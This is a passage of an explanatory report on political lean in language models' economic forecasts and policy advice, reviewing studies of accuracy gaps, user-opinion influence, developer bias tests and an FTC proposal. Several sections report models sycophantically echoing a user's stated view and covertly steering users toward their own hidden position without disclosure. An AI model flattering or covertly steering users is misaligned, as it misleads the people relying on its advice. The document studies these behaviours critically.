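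For the ideology study, Lee and colleagues looked for findings on which supporters of two economic outlooks would disagree. The intervention-oriented outlook favors government action to correct market failures, reduce inequality and expand social insurance. The market-oriented outlook favors market outcomes, individual responsibility and limited government. Four models (a GPT, a Claude, a Qwen and a Grok) read each finding without its result and wrote down which effect supporters of each outlook would expect. Both groups would expect an oil price shock to raise inflation, for example, but they would disagree about how a higher minimum wage affects employment.

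The researchers considered a finding contested if at least three of the four models assigned the two outlooks different expectations and the majority labels also differed. Of the 1,056 contested findings, 178 had results that matched neither outlook's expectation. Among the remaining 878, the result matched the intervention-oriented expectation in 507 cases and the market-oriented expectation in 371.

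Two economics professors checked the labels on 126 findings and judged about 94% and 98% of them correct. A remaining weakness is that the labeling models were told to ignore each paper's actual result but were given its title, where economists often state the result.

"Intervention" here means government action at any level. City and national rent subsidies would both count, so the study concerns whether government acts, not which level of government decides.

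### The accuracy gap and the error score

Lee and colleagues used two measures. The accuracy gap compares how often a model is right on the two kinds of findings:

accuracy gap = accuracy when the intervention-oriented answer is true − accuracy when the market-oriented answer is true

The directional error score looks only at the wrong answers:

error score = (errors that lean toward intervention − errors that lean toward the market) / all errors

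If a model made 300 errors, of which 140 leaned toward intervention, 110 toward the market and 50 toward neither, its error score would be (140 − 110)/300, or +10%.

On average, the 20 models were right 70.3% of the time when the intervention-oriented answer was true and 59.8% of the time when the market-oriented answer was true. The gap was positive for 17 of them. The other three were right more often when the market-oriented answer was true, Claude Opus 4.6 by 3.3 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash by less than a point each. Qwen 3-8B, a small open model, had the largest positive gap, at 20.3 points. The error score was positive for 15 models and averaged about +4%.

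The result doesn't depend much on the wording of the question. Lee and colleagues repeated the test on 16 of the models with six versions of the prompt, some of which reordered the possible answers. The average gap stayed between 7.4 and 9.6 points for the closed models and between 12.9 and 14.6 for the open ones. It varied much less across prompts than most of the questionnaire results did.

The gap varied widely by subject, from 20.2 points in health care to 1.0 in trade. The trade figure comes from only about 38 findings. In an earlier count of 751 findings, before the researchers corrected the data, taxation ranked lowest, with a gap of 1.0 point in the opposite direction. The large gaps in health care and welfare are therefore more reliable than the ranking of subjects with small gaps.

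All the models also did worse on contested findings than on the others. The closed models got 60.8% of the contested findings right and 74.5% of the rest. They had particular trouble with policies that made no measurable difference. Across the 19 models in *EconCausal*, Lee and colleagues report 19% accuracy on findings of no significant effect, compared with 78% on positive effects and 64% on negative ones. For a mayor choosing among shelter programs, failing to predict that a program will do nothing could easily do more harm than a ten-point political gap.

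### How a guess can produce the gap

Of the 878 correct answers, 57.7% favor intervention. A model that had learned this pattern from economics texts would lean toward intervention in uncertain cases, and that alone could produce an accuracy gap.

An invented example, which is not in the study, shows how. Suppose a model knows half the answers of each kind and guesses the rest, choosing the intervention-oriented answer 60% of the time and the market-oriented one 40% of the time. When the intervention-oriented answer is true, the model is right 50% + (60% × 50%) = 80% of the time. When the market-oriented answer is true, it is right 50% + (40% × 50%) = 70% of the time. The gap is 10 points, almost the same as the real models' average. More generally, if the model knows a share k of the answers and guesses intervention with probability p, then

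accuracy gap = (1 − k) × (2p − 1)

The invented model's error score is also close to the real one. The model misses 20% of the 507 intervention-oriented answers, or 101.4, and 30% of the 371 market-oriented ones, or 111.3. Each miss leans in the opposite direction from the correct answer, so the score is (111.3 − 101.4) / 212.7, or about +4.7%.

The invented model would have an error score of zero only if it guessed in the same proportions as the true answers. If it guessed 50 to 50 instead, it would have no accuracy gap, but its error score would be −15.5% because there are more intervention-oriented answers to miss. A slightly positive score therefore means that a model leans toward intervention a little more than the published findings do.

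The real models behave much like the invented one, although they can also answer "mixed" or "no significant effect." About 59% of their predictions favored intervention, which Lee and colleagues describe as close to the share among the true answers. The models' average accuracy implies nearly as many mistakes on the 371 market-oriented findings (about 149) as on the 507 intervention-oriented ones (about 151).

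The base rate can't explain everything, though, since models with similar overall accuracy had very different gaps:

| Model | Accuracy on all contested findings | When intervention-oriented answer is true | When market-oriented answer is true | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3-mini | 63.4% | 81.1% | 64.4% | +14.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.9% | 74.4% | 64.2% | +0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 68.6% | 69.5% | −5.9% |

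GPT-5.2's errors are about what we would expect from a model that guesses in proportion to the published record. Grok 3-mini leaned further toward intervention than that, and Sonnet 4.6 leaned less. These three models answered the same questions about the same literature, so something about the individual models must account for the difference.

Post-training is a plausible cause. Lee and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of two Qwen models. The gap widened from 11.5 to 16.4 points in the larger model and from 9.9 to 20.3 in the smaller one. As with the questionnaire results for OLMo, the lean was present before post-training and grew afterward. Two models from one developer can't show that this happens generally, and the developers of closed models don't publish enough about their training for anyone to check whether it happens in theirs.

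### What matching the questions rules out

Lee and colleagues also considered whether the gap might exist because the market-oriented findings were harder. They had GPT-5-mini rate each finding's difficulty from 1 to 5, taking into account how much economics it required and how plausible the opposite answer was. Then they paired intervention-oriented and market-oriented findings that had the same subject and difficulty. This left 287 of each kind from the earlier set of 751 findings, and the gap narrowed only slightly, from 11.5 to 10.6 points.

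They also ran a regression on all 878 findings to estimate how the true answer's political direction affected accuracy, holding constant the model, the subject, the difficulty, and whether the measured effect was positive or negative. The sign of the effect matters because models are better at predicting positive effects, so they would look biased if intervention-oriented answers were more often positive. Controlling for sign reduced the estimate by about a tenth, but the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.5 times as high when the intervention-oriented answer was true.

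This is good evidence against explanations based on unequal difficulty or a different mix of subjects, but not against the base-rate explanation. Pairing the questions doesn't change what the model learned beforehand, so the invented model would still be right 80% and 70% of the time. With equal numbers of questions on each side, its error score would rise from +4.7% to +20%.

GPT-5-mini's difficulty ratings are also questionable. It was one of the tested models, with a gap of 9.7 points, and the rating prompt included the correct answer, which can make a surprising result look easy to predict. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026), which tests models on published policy research, finds that they systematically fail on counterintuitive cases. If market-oriented findings are more often counterintuitive, for example because a rule meant to protect workers reduces their employment, models could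 miss them for that reason rather than because of a political lean. Nobody seems to have rated the 878 findings for intuitiveness, which would be a fairly easy way to test this.

### Bias or a fair summary

If the published findings are a fair sample of how policies turn out, leaning toward intervention when unsure is good forecasting. The invented model gets 75.8% of the answers right when it guesses 60 to 40 for intervention and 75% when it guesses evenly. The gain is small, but it shows the same lean that produces an accuracy gap can also make a model more accurate overall.

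The published findings may not be a fair sample. Lee and colleagues point out that researchers choose which questions to study and that some results are easier to publish than others. Economists' politics could matter too. In *Political Language in Economics*, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2022) used economists' campaign contributions and petition signatures to train an algorithm to predict whether they were on the left or the right from the wording of their articles. The predicted politics correlated with the numbers that economists reported, including estimates of how strongly top earners' taxable income responds to tax rates. Going from the estimate with the most left-wing authors to the one with the most right-wing authors lowered the implied best top tax rate from 84% to 58%.

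Jelveh and colleagues don't claim that politics caused the difference, since economists with different views may also study different data. An experiment could in principle separate the effect of politics from the effect of the data. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) used one in which 158 researchers in 71 teams stated their views on immigration policy and then analyzed the same data on immigration's effects. It reported that the researchers' views influenced the results. But *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (Auspurg and Brüderl, 2026) found that a coding error had in effect left out 80 data points from four teams whose results went against the hypothesis. With the error corrected, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The correlation that Jelveh and colleagues found still makes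 the literature an imperfect standard, but it doesn't tell us how far off the literature is or in which direction.

Even a fair base rate would be a poor guide to one proposal. Labor and finance are the largest subjects among the contested findings, but the mayor wants to know about shelters. If a model predicts that a program will probably work because government programs studied in leading journals often do, the mayor gets a reasonable starting point but learns very little about the program itself.

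The dataset also can't test the suspicion about measurable policies because, like Chupilkin's experiment, it includes only outcomes that somebody measures.

### Adding an example from another study

In practice, an official might paste a relevant study into the prompt. Lee and colleagues tested whether this changes the gap by giving the models one example finding from a related paper. The example was either uncontested, or had a true answer that favored intervention or the market. Averaging their results over all 20 models gives these accuracies:

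| Example in the prompt | When intervention-oriented answer is true | When market-oriented answer is true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 59.8% |
| Uncontested finding | 62.8% | 61.2% |
| Intervention-oriented finding | 63.9% | 62.8% |
| Market-oriented finding | 60.6% | 63.2% |

Lee and colleagues rightly conclude that one example doesn't reliably correct the asymmetry, because examples that favored the true answer's side often failed to make the models more accurate. They don't emphasize that, on average, the gap nearly disappears or slightly reverses with any kind of example, even an uncontested one. The gap shrinks mainly because the models become less accurate on the intervention-oriented findings, so this is hardly an improvement.

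The comparison is imperfect because the researchers could use only findings for which they had a sufficiently similar example. The gap may have been small for those findings even without examples. Running the test without examples on the same findings would show whether it was.

The parent study, *EconCausal*, had a clearer result about pasted evidence, and it is more relevant to the worry about local knowledge. Lee and colleagues gave 19 models a finding from one setting and had them predict the result of a comparable study in another. In one pair, the first study was a field experiment on insurance subsidies in Jiangxi, China, and the second was about a subsidized American insurance exchange. When the two studies had found different effects, the models were right 44% of the time, compared with 56% on the same questions without the first study. An unrelated finding lowered accuracy by only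 about 4 points, so most of the drop came from models applying a relevant result to a setting where it didn't hold.

The mayor should expect this mistake. If she pastes in an evaluation showing that a housing program succeeded in a city with thousands of empty apartments, the model may predict the same success in her city, which has almost none. Describing the local setting to the model should help somewhat. In *EconCausal*, a short description of the economic context raised average accuracy from 68% to 74%. Lengthening the descriptions from 100 to 300 words added less than one percentage point.

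Human experts aren't obviously better at the task. Three economists answered ten questions of each type. They did better than the closed models when the two studies disagreed (47% to 36%), but worse at predicting a single study's result. With so few questions, either difference could be due to chance.

### Tests of newer models

The newest models in the ideology study include GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. Lee and colleagues found that the gap was generally smaller or reversed in the most recent releases they tested. One possible reason, based on the formula above, is that a model that has learned more of the answers guesses less, so the gap shrinks even if its guesses lean as far as before. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate of the 20 models, was correct about 83% of the time on each kind of finding. But Sonnet 4.6 was much less accurate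 and also had almost no gap, so learning more of the answers can't be the only reason.

No published study appears to have repeated the political comparison on the models of late 2026. The nearest recent evidence on the direction of errors is *Directional Hallucinations* (2026), which tested models on a different task, answering questions about news articles, where the answers can be checked against the source. When the models made things up, the invented content tended to lean left even if the article leaned right. The base rate of economics findings can't explain that lean, although the base rate of news writing might.

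Other researchers have tested newer models' predictions of policy effects without dividing them by ideology. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans that economists file publicly before they have results. She used only papers released after each model's training data ended and gave the models no web access. These restrictions address a problem in *EconCausal*, where closed models could identify the source paper for about 23% of the questions. Identifying the paper was not robustly linked to answering correctly, however.

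Vivalt also had the models predict the size of each effect as well as its direction. She measured effects in standard deviations, which put outcomes such as income and test scores on a common scale. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect from the other papers. The models also gave a range for each effect that was supposed to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time, and errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider.

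Accuracy this high limits how large a political gap the models can have overall, but they could still have a large one on the contested questions, which would be a minority. Vivalt's sample also favors well-documented studies, most of them randomized trials. These trials tend to test programs such as training courses or cash payments, and economists can seldom randomize which level of government runs a country's shelters.

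*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho et al., 2026) tested 13 models on predicting how American households behave, including how they respond to policy, which is part of predicting a policy's second-order effects. The tasks included household spending after the 2008 stimulus payments and whether unemployed people found work under different lengths of unemployment insurance. On the policy tasks with numerical answers, Claude Fable 5.1's error was 13.6% lower than the error from assuming that households wouldn't respond at all. An older statistical method trained on the survey data beat every language model on most tasks in the benchmark. The language models systematically overestimated some outcomes and underestimated others, so a single correction for optimism about policy would make some predictions worse.

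## Advice to a user who already has a view

The prediction tests gave models the setting of a study without hinting at which result the asker hoped for. Officials usually reveal more about what they want. A mayor leaning toward the neighborhood scheme will probably say so when she asks for help, and the model may then sycophantically mix her opinion with its own position. A questionnaire score doesn't predict that mixture, because a model that consistently picks one side when forced to choose can still argue the other for a user who prefers it.

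### Own influence and ask influence

In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) measured the mixture with 220 questions that they considered to have no correct answer. Fifty were about public policy, such as whether to replace means-tested welfare with a universal basic income. The rest were about moral dilemmas, etiquette, software engineering, and how far to trust AI. They tested six models: GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Ministral 14B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen3.8-27B.

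For each question, the researchers wrote two opposing one-sentence answers and prompted the model in four ways, each time in a new conversation. In the forced choice version, the model had to choose a side. In the advocacy version, it wrote the strongest case for a side that the user named. In the hypothetical version, the user said they had been asked the question and leaned toward one side, and asked for help thinking it through. The advice version was the same except that the user had to make the decision themselves.

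Pradhan and colleagues treated the side a model picked most often in six forced choices as its own position, by which they mean a pattern of behavior and not a belief. Two other models then scored every other reply from −4 to 4, according to which answer it supported and how strongly, without seeing which model had written it. The researchers set the signs so that a positive score always meant support for the tested model's own side. If a is the score when the user leans toward that side and b is the score when the user leans against it, then

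own influence = (a + b) / 2

ask influence = (a − b) / 2

Suppose a model picks the national homelessness target over the neighborhood scheme when it has to choose. Its reply to a ministry official who likes the target scores +3, and its reply to a mayor who likes the scheme scores −1. Own influence is (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and ask influence is (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so the user's opinion affected the advice twice as much as the model's position did. A model that always fully agreed with the user would score +4 and −4, for an own influence of 0 and an ask influence of 4. Grok did the opposite in the paper's example on whether governments should cancel student debt at scale. Its replies to a supporter and an opponent both rejected cancellation and scored +4, for an own influence of 4 and an ask influence of 0.

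In the advocacy version, all six models argued either side at nearly full strength. Ask influence averaged 3.87, and own influence was close to zero. So when a model favors its own side in the other versions, it does so even though it can argue for the opposite one.

### Policy advice from six models

The table shows results for the hypothetical version of the policy questions. The two columns of average scores can be calculated from the first two columns, where a is own influence plus ask influence and b is own influence minus ask influence.

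| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Score when user leans toward model's side | Score when user leans against it | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | +3.34 | −2.74 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | +3.09 | −2.59 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | +2.94 | −2.56 | 5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | +2.93 | +0.11 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | +0.98 | −0.36 | 89% |
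| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | +0.68 | −0.60 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly argued for whatever the user already thought. Sonnet and Muse reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies. Grok pushed its own side much harder than the others did. Pradhan and colleagues describe it as overriding the user, which is accurate for student debt and drug pricing, where all its replies began with "No," but too strong as an average. Grok's replies to users who disagreed with it averaged close to zero, and it nearly always reached a verdict, so it probably sided with those users on many questions.

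Sonnet and Muse look alike in the table, but when they had to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%. Muse therefore fits the earlier suggestion that caution in free answers can hide a preference that a forced choice reveals. An official who asked Muse for advice would see almost nothing of that preference.

The models also pushed their own side least on policy, and each pushed more than four times as hard on the moral dilemmas. Across all subjects, the models followed the user somewhat less in the advice version, where ask influence fell by about half a point. A mayor who presents the decision as her own may therefore meet slightly more resistance than a staffer who asks about it in general.

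These figures come from a single English template for each way of asking, and the user always leaned one way. "Help me think this through" is also ambiguous after a stated opinion, because some people would want objections and others would want help building their case. A high ask influence therefore partly reflects how the model interpreted the request.

### Stated opinions and political labels

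The users in this experiment gave only an opinion, while the self-declared conservative Republican in Törnberg and Schimmel's questionnaire study gave only a political identity. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* tests the two separately and together. Its 450 policy dilemmas covered the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy, and each came with a short invented news item containing evidence for both sides. Thirteen models commented on the item, which was presented alone, with a description of the user's political type, with a first-person opinion, or with both. The researchers scored each comment from −10 (left) to 10 (right) and subtracted the score for the item alone.

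The models most swayed by a user's opinion weren't necessarily the ones most swayed by a user's label. An opinion and a label together usually moved a model less than the sum of their separate effects. Giving the model a political persona of its own changed its starting position but had little effect on how far the user moved it.

A mayor who leaves her party out of the prompt has therefore removed only one of two influences. The size of the label effect is less certain. Prompts with a label told the model that it was writing an analysis for a user with that background, which could work as an instruction, as in Törnberg and Schimmel's study. The prompt also told the model not to mention the user's political type, so the model couldn't disclose that it was tailoring the answer.

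### Whether the user is told

Pradhan and colleagues also checked whether models reveal that they have a position. Two models labeled each reply for one-sided criticism or praise, and separately for whether it presented a view as the model's own. Across all five subjects, hypothetical replies one-sidedly criticized the user's position 46% of the time when the user disagreed with the model's forced choice, and 16% of the time when the user agreed with it. Only 15% of the critical replies presented a view as the model's own. Sonnet did so in 42% of its critical replies, GPT in 9%, Grok in 1% and Muse in none.

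The researchers call undisclosed criticism and praise "covert steering," but the term fits some replies better than others. Grok's reply "No, governments should not cancel student debt at scale" counts as undisclosed because Grok didn't present it as an opinion, yet the disagreement is obvious. One Sonnet reply that the paper gives as a covert example even includes the words "My tentative take." The mayor would find steering harder to notice if a model offered to test her plan and then raised stronger objections than it would after making the same offer to a supporter of the rival plan.

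Some of the criticism was also good advice rather than an arbitrary preference. One etiquette question was whether to stand in the aisle as soon as the plane lands, and in the advice version the plane was still taxiing. One moral dilemma involved an executive who could secretly read a competitor's confidential plans. The policy questions probably have fewer clear answers, but the disclosure figures don't separate them from the other subjects.

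### Inside the open models

The weights of Ministral, Muse and Qwen are public, so the researchers could look for the models' positions in their internal calculations. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers used a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict whether the position in a prompt was the one the model had picked in the forced choice. They fitted the probe on some questions and tested it on others.

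On the policy questions, the probe correctly predicted Ministral's own position 88% of the time, compared with a baseline of 53%. Ministral also followed users more closely on policy than the other models did. The model therefore contained information about its own position, even though its replies showed hardly any trace of it. A probe fitted on one way of asking also worked on the others.

Models don't necessarily use all the information a probe can find, so Pradhan and colleagues tried changing it. They subtracted the average activations for prompts the model disagreed with from the average for prompts it agreed with. They then pushed the activations at two layers along the resulting direction, away from the model's own side. At full strength, the push was three times the usual gap between agreement and disagreement. Qwen's average score in the hypothetical version went from +1.29 to −1.76.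 Ministral's replies reversed too, while Muse's barely moved. An equally large push in a random direction changed very little. In the advocacy version, all three models still argued the side the user had requested when pushed at full strength.

This is good evidence that the internal signal can change the advice. It is weaker evidence that the signal normally causes the tilt, because deleting it left the replies unchanged. The researchers' explanation, that the model stores the same information in more than one place, is plausible but untested here. At full strength, the intervention also garbled about half of Ministral's replies, which the researchers excluded. At half strength, 96% of the replies were usable and moved in the same direction. Nobody outside the companies that make GPT, Grok and Sonnet can run this experiment on those models.

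### The developers' tests

Anthropic and OpenAI both test their models for political slant. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help for opposing political sides, such as an essay supporting the Democrats' health policy and one supporting the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. If a model wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, the pair got a low score.

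In Anthropic's test, the scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. The differences among the top four are too small to matter. Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their companies' standing instructions but ran Gemini and GPT-5 without any. It acknowledges that such instructions can noticeably change the results.

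The choice of grader also mattered somewhat. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. But according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

Newer models have replaced all six models in Pradhan and colleagues' study. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, perform similarly to its earlier models on prompts about bias and integrity. Anthropic also evaluated Claude Sonnet 5, one of the six, for political even-handedness.

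OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested models on about 500 prompts, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from an angry liberal question to an angry conservative one. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored as high as 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Angry liberal prompts biased the answers more than angry conservative ones did.

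OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users show signs of political bias. That figure includes answers about recipes and homework, so it doesn't measure how often answers about housing policy are slanted.

Pradhan and colleagues argue that a model can do well on tests like Anthropic's and still steer users in its advice, because all six models they tested argued for an assigned side almost perfectly. For example, Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's test, but its successor, Grok 4.6, favored its own side most strongly in policy advice. The argument is slightly unfair to Anthropic, whose prompts also include direct requests for an opinion. But Anthropic's score is an average over nine kinds of task, so balanced essays can offset unbalanced advice. Neither company first checks which side the model picks, so a grader doesn't know which direction of bias to look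 for.

OpenAI's test should in principle catch the opposite problem, since amplifying the user's view is one of the five faults it checks for. OpenAI wants a model's reasoning and coverage to stay the same however the question is slanted. Yet when users took the opposite side on Pradhan and colleagues' policy questions, GPT-5.6 Terra's average score moved by 5.5 points on a scale 8 points wide. This looks like a failure by OpenAI's standard, unless mentioning an opinion while asking for help thinking counts as asking for one side's case.

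### What the companies want their models to do

The 2025 documents also describe the behavior each company wanted. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, lean toward balanced information, and use neutral terms where possible. It also wants Claude to present several perspectives when there is no factual or moral consensus, and to make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be objective by default while leaving the user in control.

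Anthropic applies these standards on its own platforms, but organizations that build tools on Claude can configure it to reflect their values, within Anthropic's usage policy. A ministry could give its staff an assistant that favors the ministry's program, and a city official who used the same tool might not know it had been configured that way.

It's also unclear whether these rules cover the mayor's question. Anthropic has trained Claude to withhold its opinion on subjects including abortion, gun control, immigration and political parties. Whether a ministry or a city should run the shelters is just as contested among the people involved, but it can easily look like an administrative question.

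### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, voted 2–0 to request public comments on a draft policy statement that would treat some political slant as deception. The FTC (2026) says that customers expect objectivity and accuracy, so a company may be deceiving them if it distorts its system's outputs to pursue undisclosed ideological objectives.

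The FTC's draft policy statement was aimed at state laws as well as companies. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the draft singled out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which can make AI companies liable for discriminatory outcomes when customers use their products. The FTC argued that a company might distort factual answers to comply with the act. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, a law firm's analysis, suggests that a company could satisfy both sets of rules by telling users, prominently and persistently, that its system puts something else, such as state law, ahead of the accuracy they expect.

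The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposed the draft. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. In a joint comment, EFF (2026) and its partners objected that the policy would violate the First Amendment, exceed the FTC's powers, and be vague enough to let officials pressure AI developers informally. The comment period closed on July 31, the last step in the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026), and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version.

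Even a final version of the draft might do little about a lean toward central control, because the draft concerns objectives that a company pursues and hides. Pradhan and colleagues attribute the differences between models to training but can't tell whether anybody intended them. If a model picked up a preference for central control from ministries' publications, that preference would serve no objective of its developer.

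### Whether slant moves readers

A slant matters less if readers ignore it. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,912 people read about two historical events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the Third World Liberation Front student protests of 1968. Some read the Wikipedia entries, some read summaries that GPT-4o had written without any instruction to persuade, and others read GPT-4o summaries with a deliberately liberal or conservative framing.

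People who read the ordinary GPT-4o summaries expressed slightly more liberal opinions about the events than people who read Wikipedia, a statistically significant difference. Daniel Karell, the senior author, described it as the difference between leaning toward a moderate stance and leaning toward a somewhat liberal one. He thinks the effect could build up in people who often use chatbots for facts, though the study measured each participant's opinions after a single exercise. The summaries with a conservative framing had a significant effect only on conservative readers.

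The comparison shows that GPT-4o's summaries had a more liberal effect on readers than Wikipedia's entries, but it can't show which was closer to neutral. Most readers presumably had no firm opinion about a strike in 1919, whereas a mayor knows much more about her city's shelters and may be harder to persuade. Pradhan and colleagues cite other research that found no detectable effect from ordinary conversation with a model.

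Warning people about a model's bias might help. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans, each of whom disagreed with most economists about some policy. ChatGPT tried to change their minds in three exchanges, and it was less persuasive when people had been warned that it was biased. Some of the warnings described a bias against the participant's own party, which gives people a motive to resist. A warning that a model tends to favor national programs wouldn't give most officials that motive. The warnings in the experiment also made people less receptive to a view that most economists hold, so a warning could make good advice less effective.

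### Consequences for a centralizing lean

None of these tests measures whether advice favors central control, measurable aims or fixed plans. In policy advice from Ministral, Qwen and GPT, the user's opinion had roughly ten or more times as much influence as the model's position. If that also holds for questions about central control, an official with a firm opinion would mostly get it back with better arguments, and the model's own preference would mainly affect officials who haven't made up their minds. Pradhan and colleagues didn't report results for undecided users.

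Models that support the user's existing view could add to centralization without favoring it themselves. If ministry staff consult them more often than neighborhood groups do, and tend to like national targets, the models will write more arguments for national targets than against them. A test that measured only the model's own position would not detect this effect.

The models may also be less restrained on policy when a question sounds technical. Sonnet rarely reached a verdict on the policy questions, but it took sides on whether a small team should keep its code in one shared repository or several separate ones. Its example replies favored the single repository whichever way the user leaned, scoring +2.0 for a user who already preferred it and +2.5 for one who didn't. Own influence for that pair is 2.25, higher than Grok's average on policy. This example is about code rather than government,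 and a single repository may well suit a small team. But an official's question about whether shelters should use one national database or several local ones sounds much more like software than politics, and the answer could determine what every city has to count.

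## Comparison with experts, caseworkers and simulations

A model that recommends one national shelter database would add little to centralization if nearly every official in the same position would choose one too. Comparing models with people can show whether models favor centralized, measurable policies more than the people they would advise or replace, and how much those people disagree with one another. Because practitioners may share a bias, the comparison can't show who is right.

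These comparisons depend heavily on which people the model is compared with. In a study by Ke and colleagues, experts judged that DeepSeek-R1 gave clearer quantitative objectives than human researchers did. The study had first discarded papers with minimal or overly general recommendations, so its human benchmark was probably more concrete than typical academic advice, which makes DeepSeek-R1's advantage more notable. For companies that evade social security contributions for delivery riders, the model proposed fines of two to three times the amount owed, while the human researchers called for stricter supervision without giving a figure. The model might not have stood out against civil servants, who have to write such figures into regulations.

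In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026), models chose between pairs of Chilean policy proposals, and their choices matched those of Chilean adults 53% to 61% of the time, where chance is 50%. A simple prediction based on each proposal's popularity matched the adults' choices more often. The models' low agreement with people is not by itself evidence that they lean in any direction, because a model that made random mistakes would also score close to 50%.

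### ChatGPT and climate-policy scientists

*Comparing advice on climate policy between academic experts and ChatGPT* (Salekpay, van den Bergh and Savin, 2024) compares ChatGPT's answers to questions from an earlier survey with those of almost 800 scientists who had published on climate policy. ChatGPT's stated knowledge cutoff was April 2023, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest.

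ChatGPT and the experts both rated the importance of direct regulation, carbon taxes and support for innovation at about 4 out of 5. They differed most on providing information, such as education and ecolabels, which the experts rated 3.7 and ChatGPT rated 2. ChatGPT also gave somewhat lower ratings to subsidies for adopting clean technology and to cap-and-trade, in which a government limits total emissions and companies trade permits.

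ChatGPT rated direct regulation and adoption subsidies as inefficient, while the experts rated both much higher, so its ratings favored state direction no more than theirs did. Salekpay and colleagues, citing recent evidence, tended to agree with ChatGPT on these policies, so the human benchmark may have been wrong in this case.

One survey question came close to asking about centralization: whether carbon pricing "decentralizes policy, thus reducing regulators' need for information." ChatGPT gave this 4 out of 5, while the experts' opinions varied widely. The statement is a version of Hayek's argument about prices, since a government that taxes carbon doesn't need to know which factory can cut emissions most cheaply. But agreeing with it is a judgment about how a tax works, not a preference for local decisions. A carbon tax lets companies choose how to cut emissions, but one authority sets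 the rate for all of them. ChatGPT also agreed that carbon pricing is easier than other instruments to extend and harmonize globally, which someone who favored central control might consider its main advantage.

ChatGPT rated effectiveness, efficiency, equity and feasibility as "extremely important" criteria for judging a policy. Only 6.5% of the experts gave all four the top rating. When Salekpay and colleagues later asked ChatGPT to name the main criteria itself, it left out effectiveness. They report only one set of ChatGPT's answers to the survey, so some of the differences from the experts could have disappeared if they had asked again.

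Another early comparison, *Large Language Models as Data Sources* (2025), had GPT-4 score climate and sustainability policies on several quality-of-life indicators and combined the scores into a ranking. The ranking roughly agreed with an informed human assessment overall, but it could still have differed consistently on one kind of policy.

### Homelessness decisions and local experts

*What Would an LLM Do?* (Le Coz, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers homelessness, the mayor's subject. It uses 170 scenarios, 40 each for Barcelona, Johannesburg, South Bend in Indiana, and Macau, plus ten that name no city. In each one, a nonprofit has to choose among four policies. In the first Barcelona scenario, it must recommend whether to spend €24 million from the European Union on 92 apartments made from shipping containers, the purchase of existing flats, rent vouchers with job coaching, or a community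 land trust that residents would run.

One expert in each of three cities ranked the options in ten local scenarios and in the ten that named no city. Six models did the same task, and the paper compares GPT-4.1 with two of the experts in detail. Its measure of how similar two rankings are is Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of options in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Each scenario has four options, which make six pairs, so the ten scenarios give 60 pairs. The last column below converts tau into the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order. On average, random rankings would agree on 30 pairs and on two or three of the ten first choices.

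| Comparison | Scenarios | Same first choice | Tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Johannesburg expert | Johannesburg | 5 of 10 | 0.20 | 36 of 60 |
| GPT-4.1 and South Bend expert | South Bend | 6 of 10 | 0.10 | 33 of 60 |
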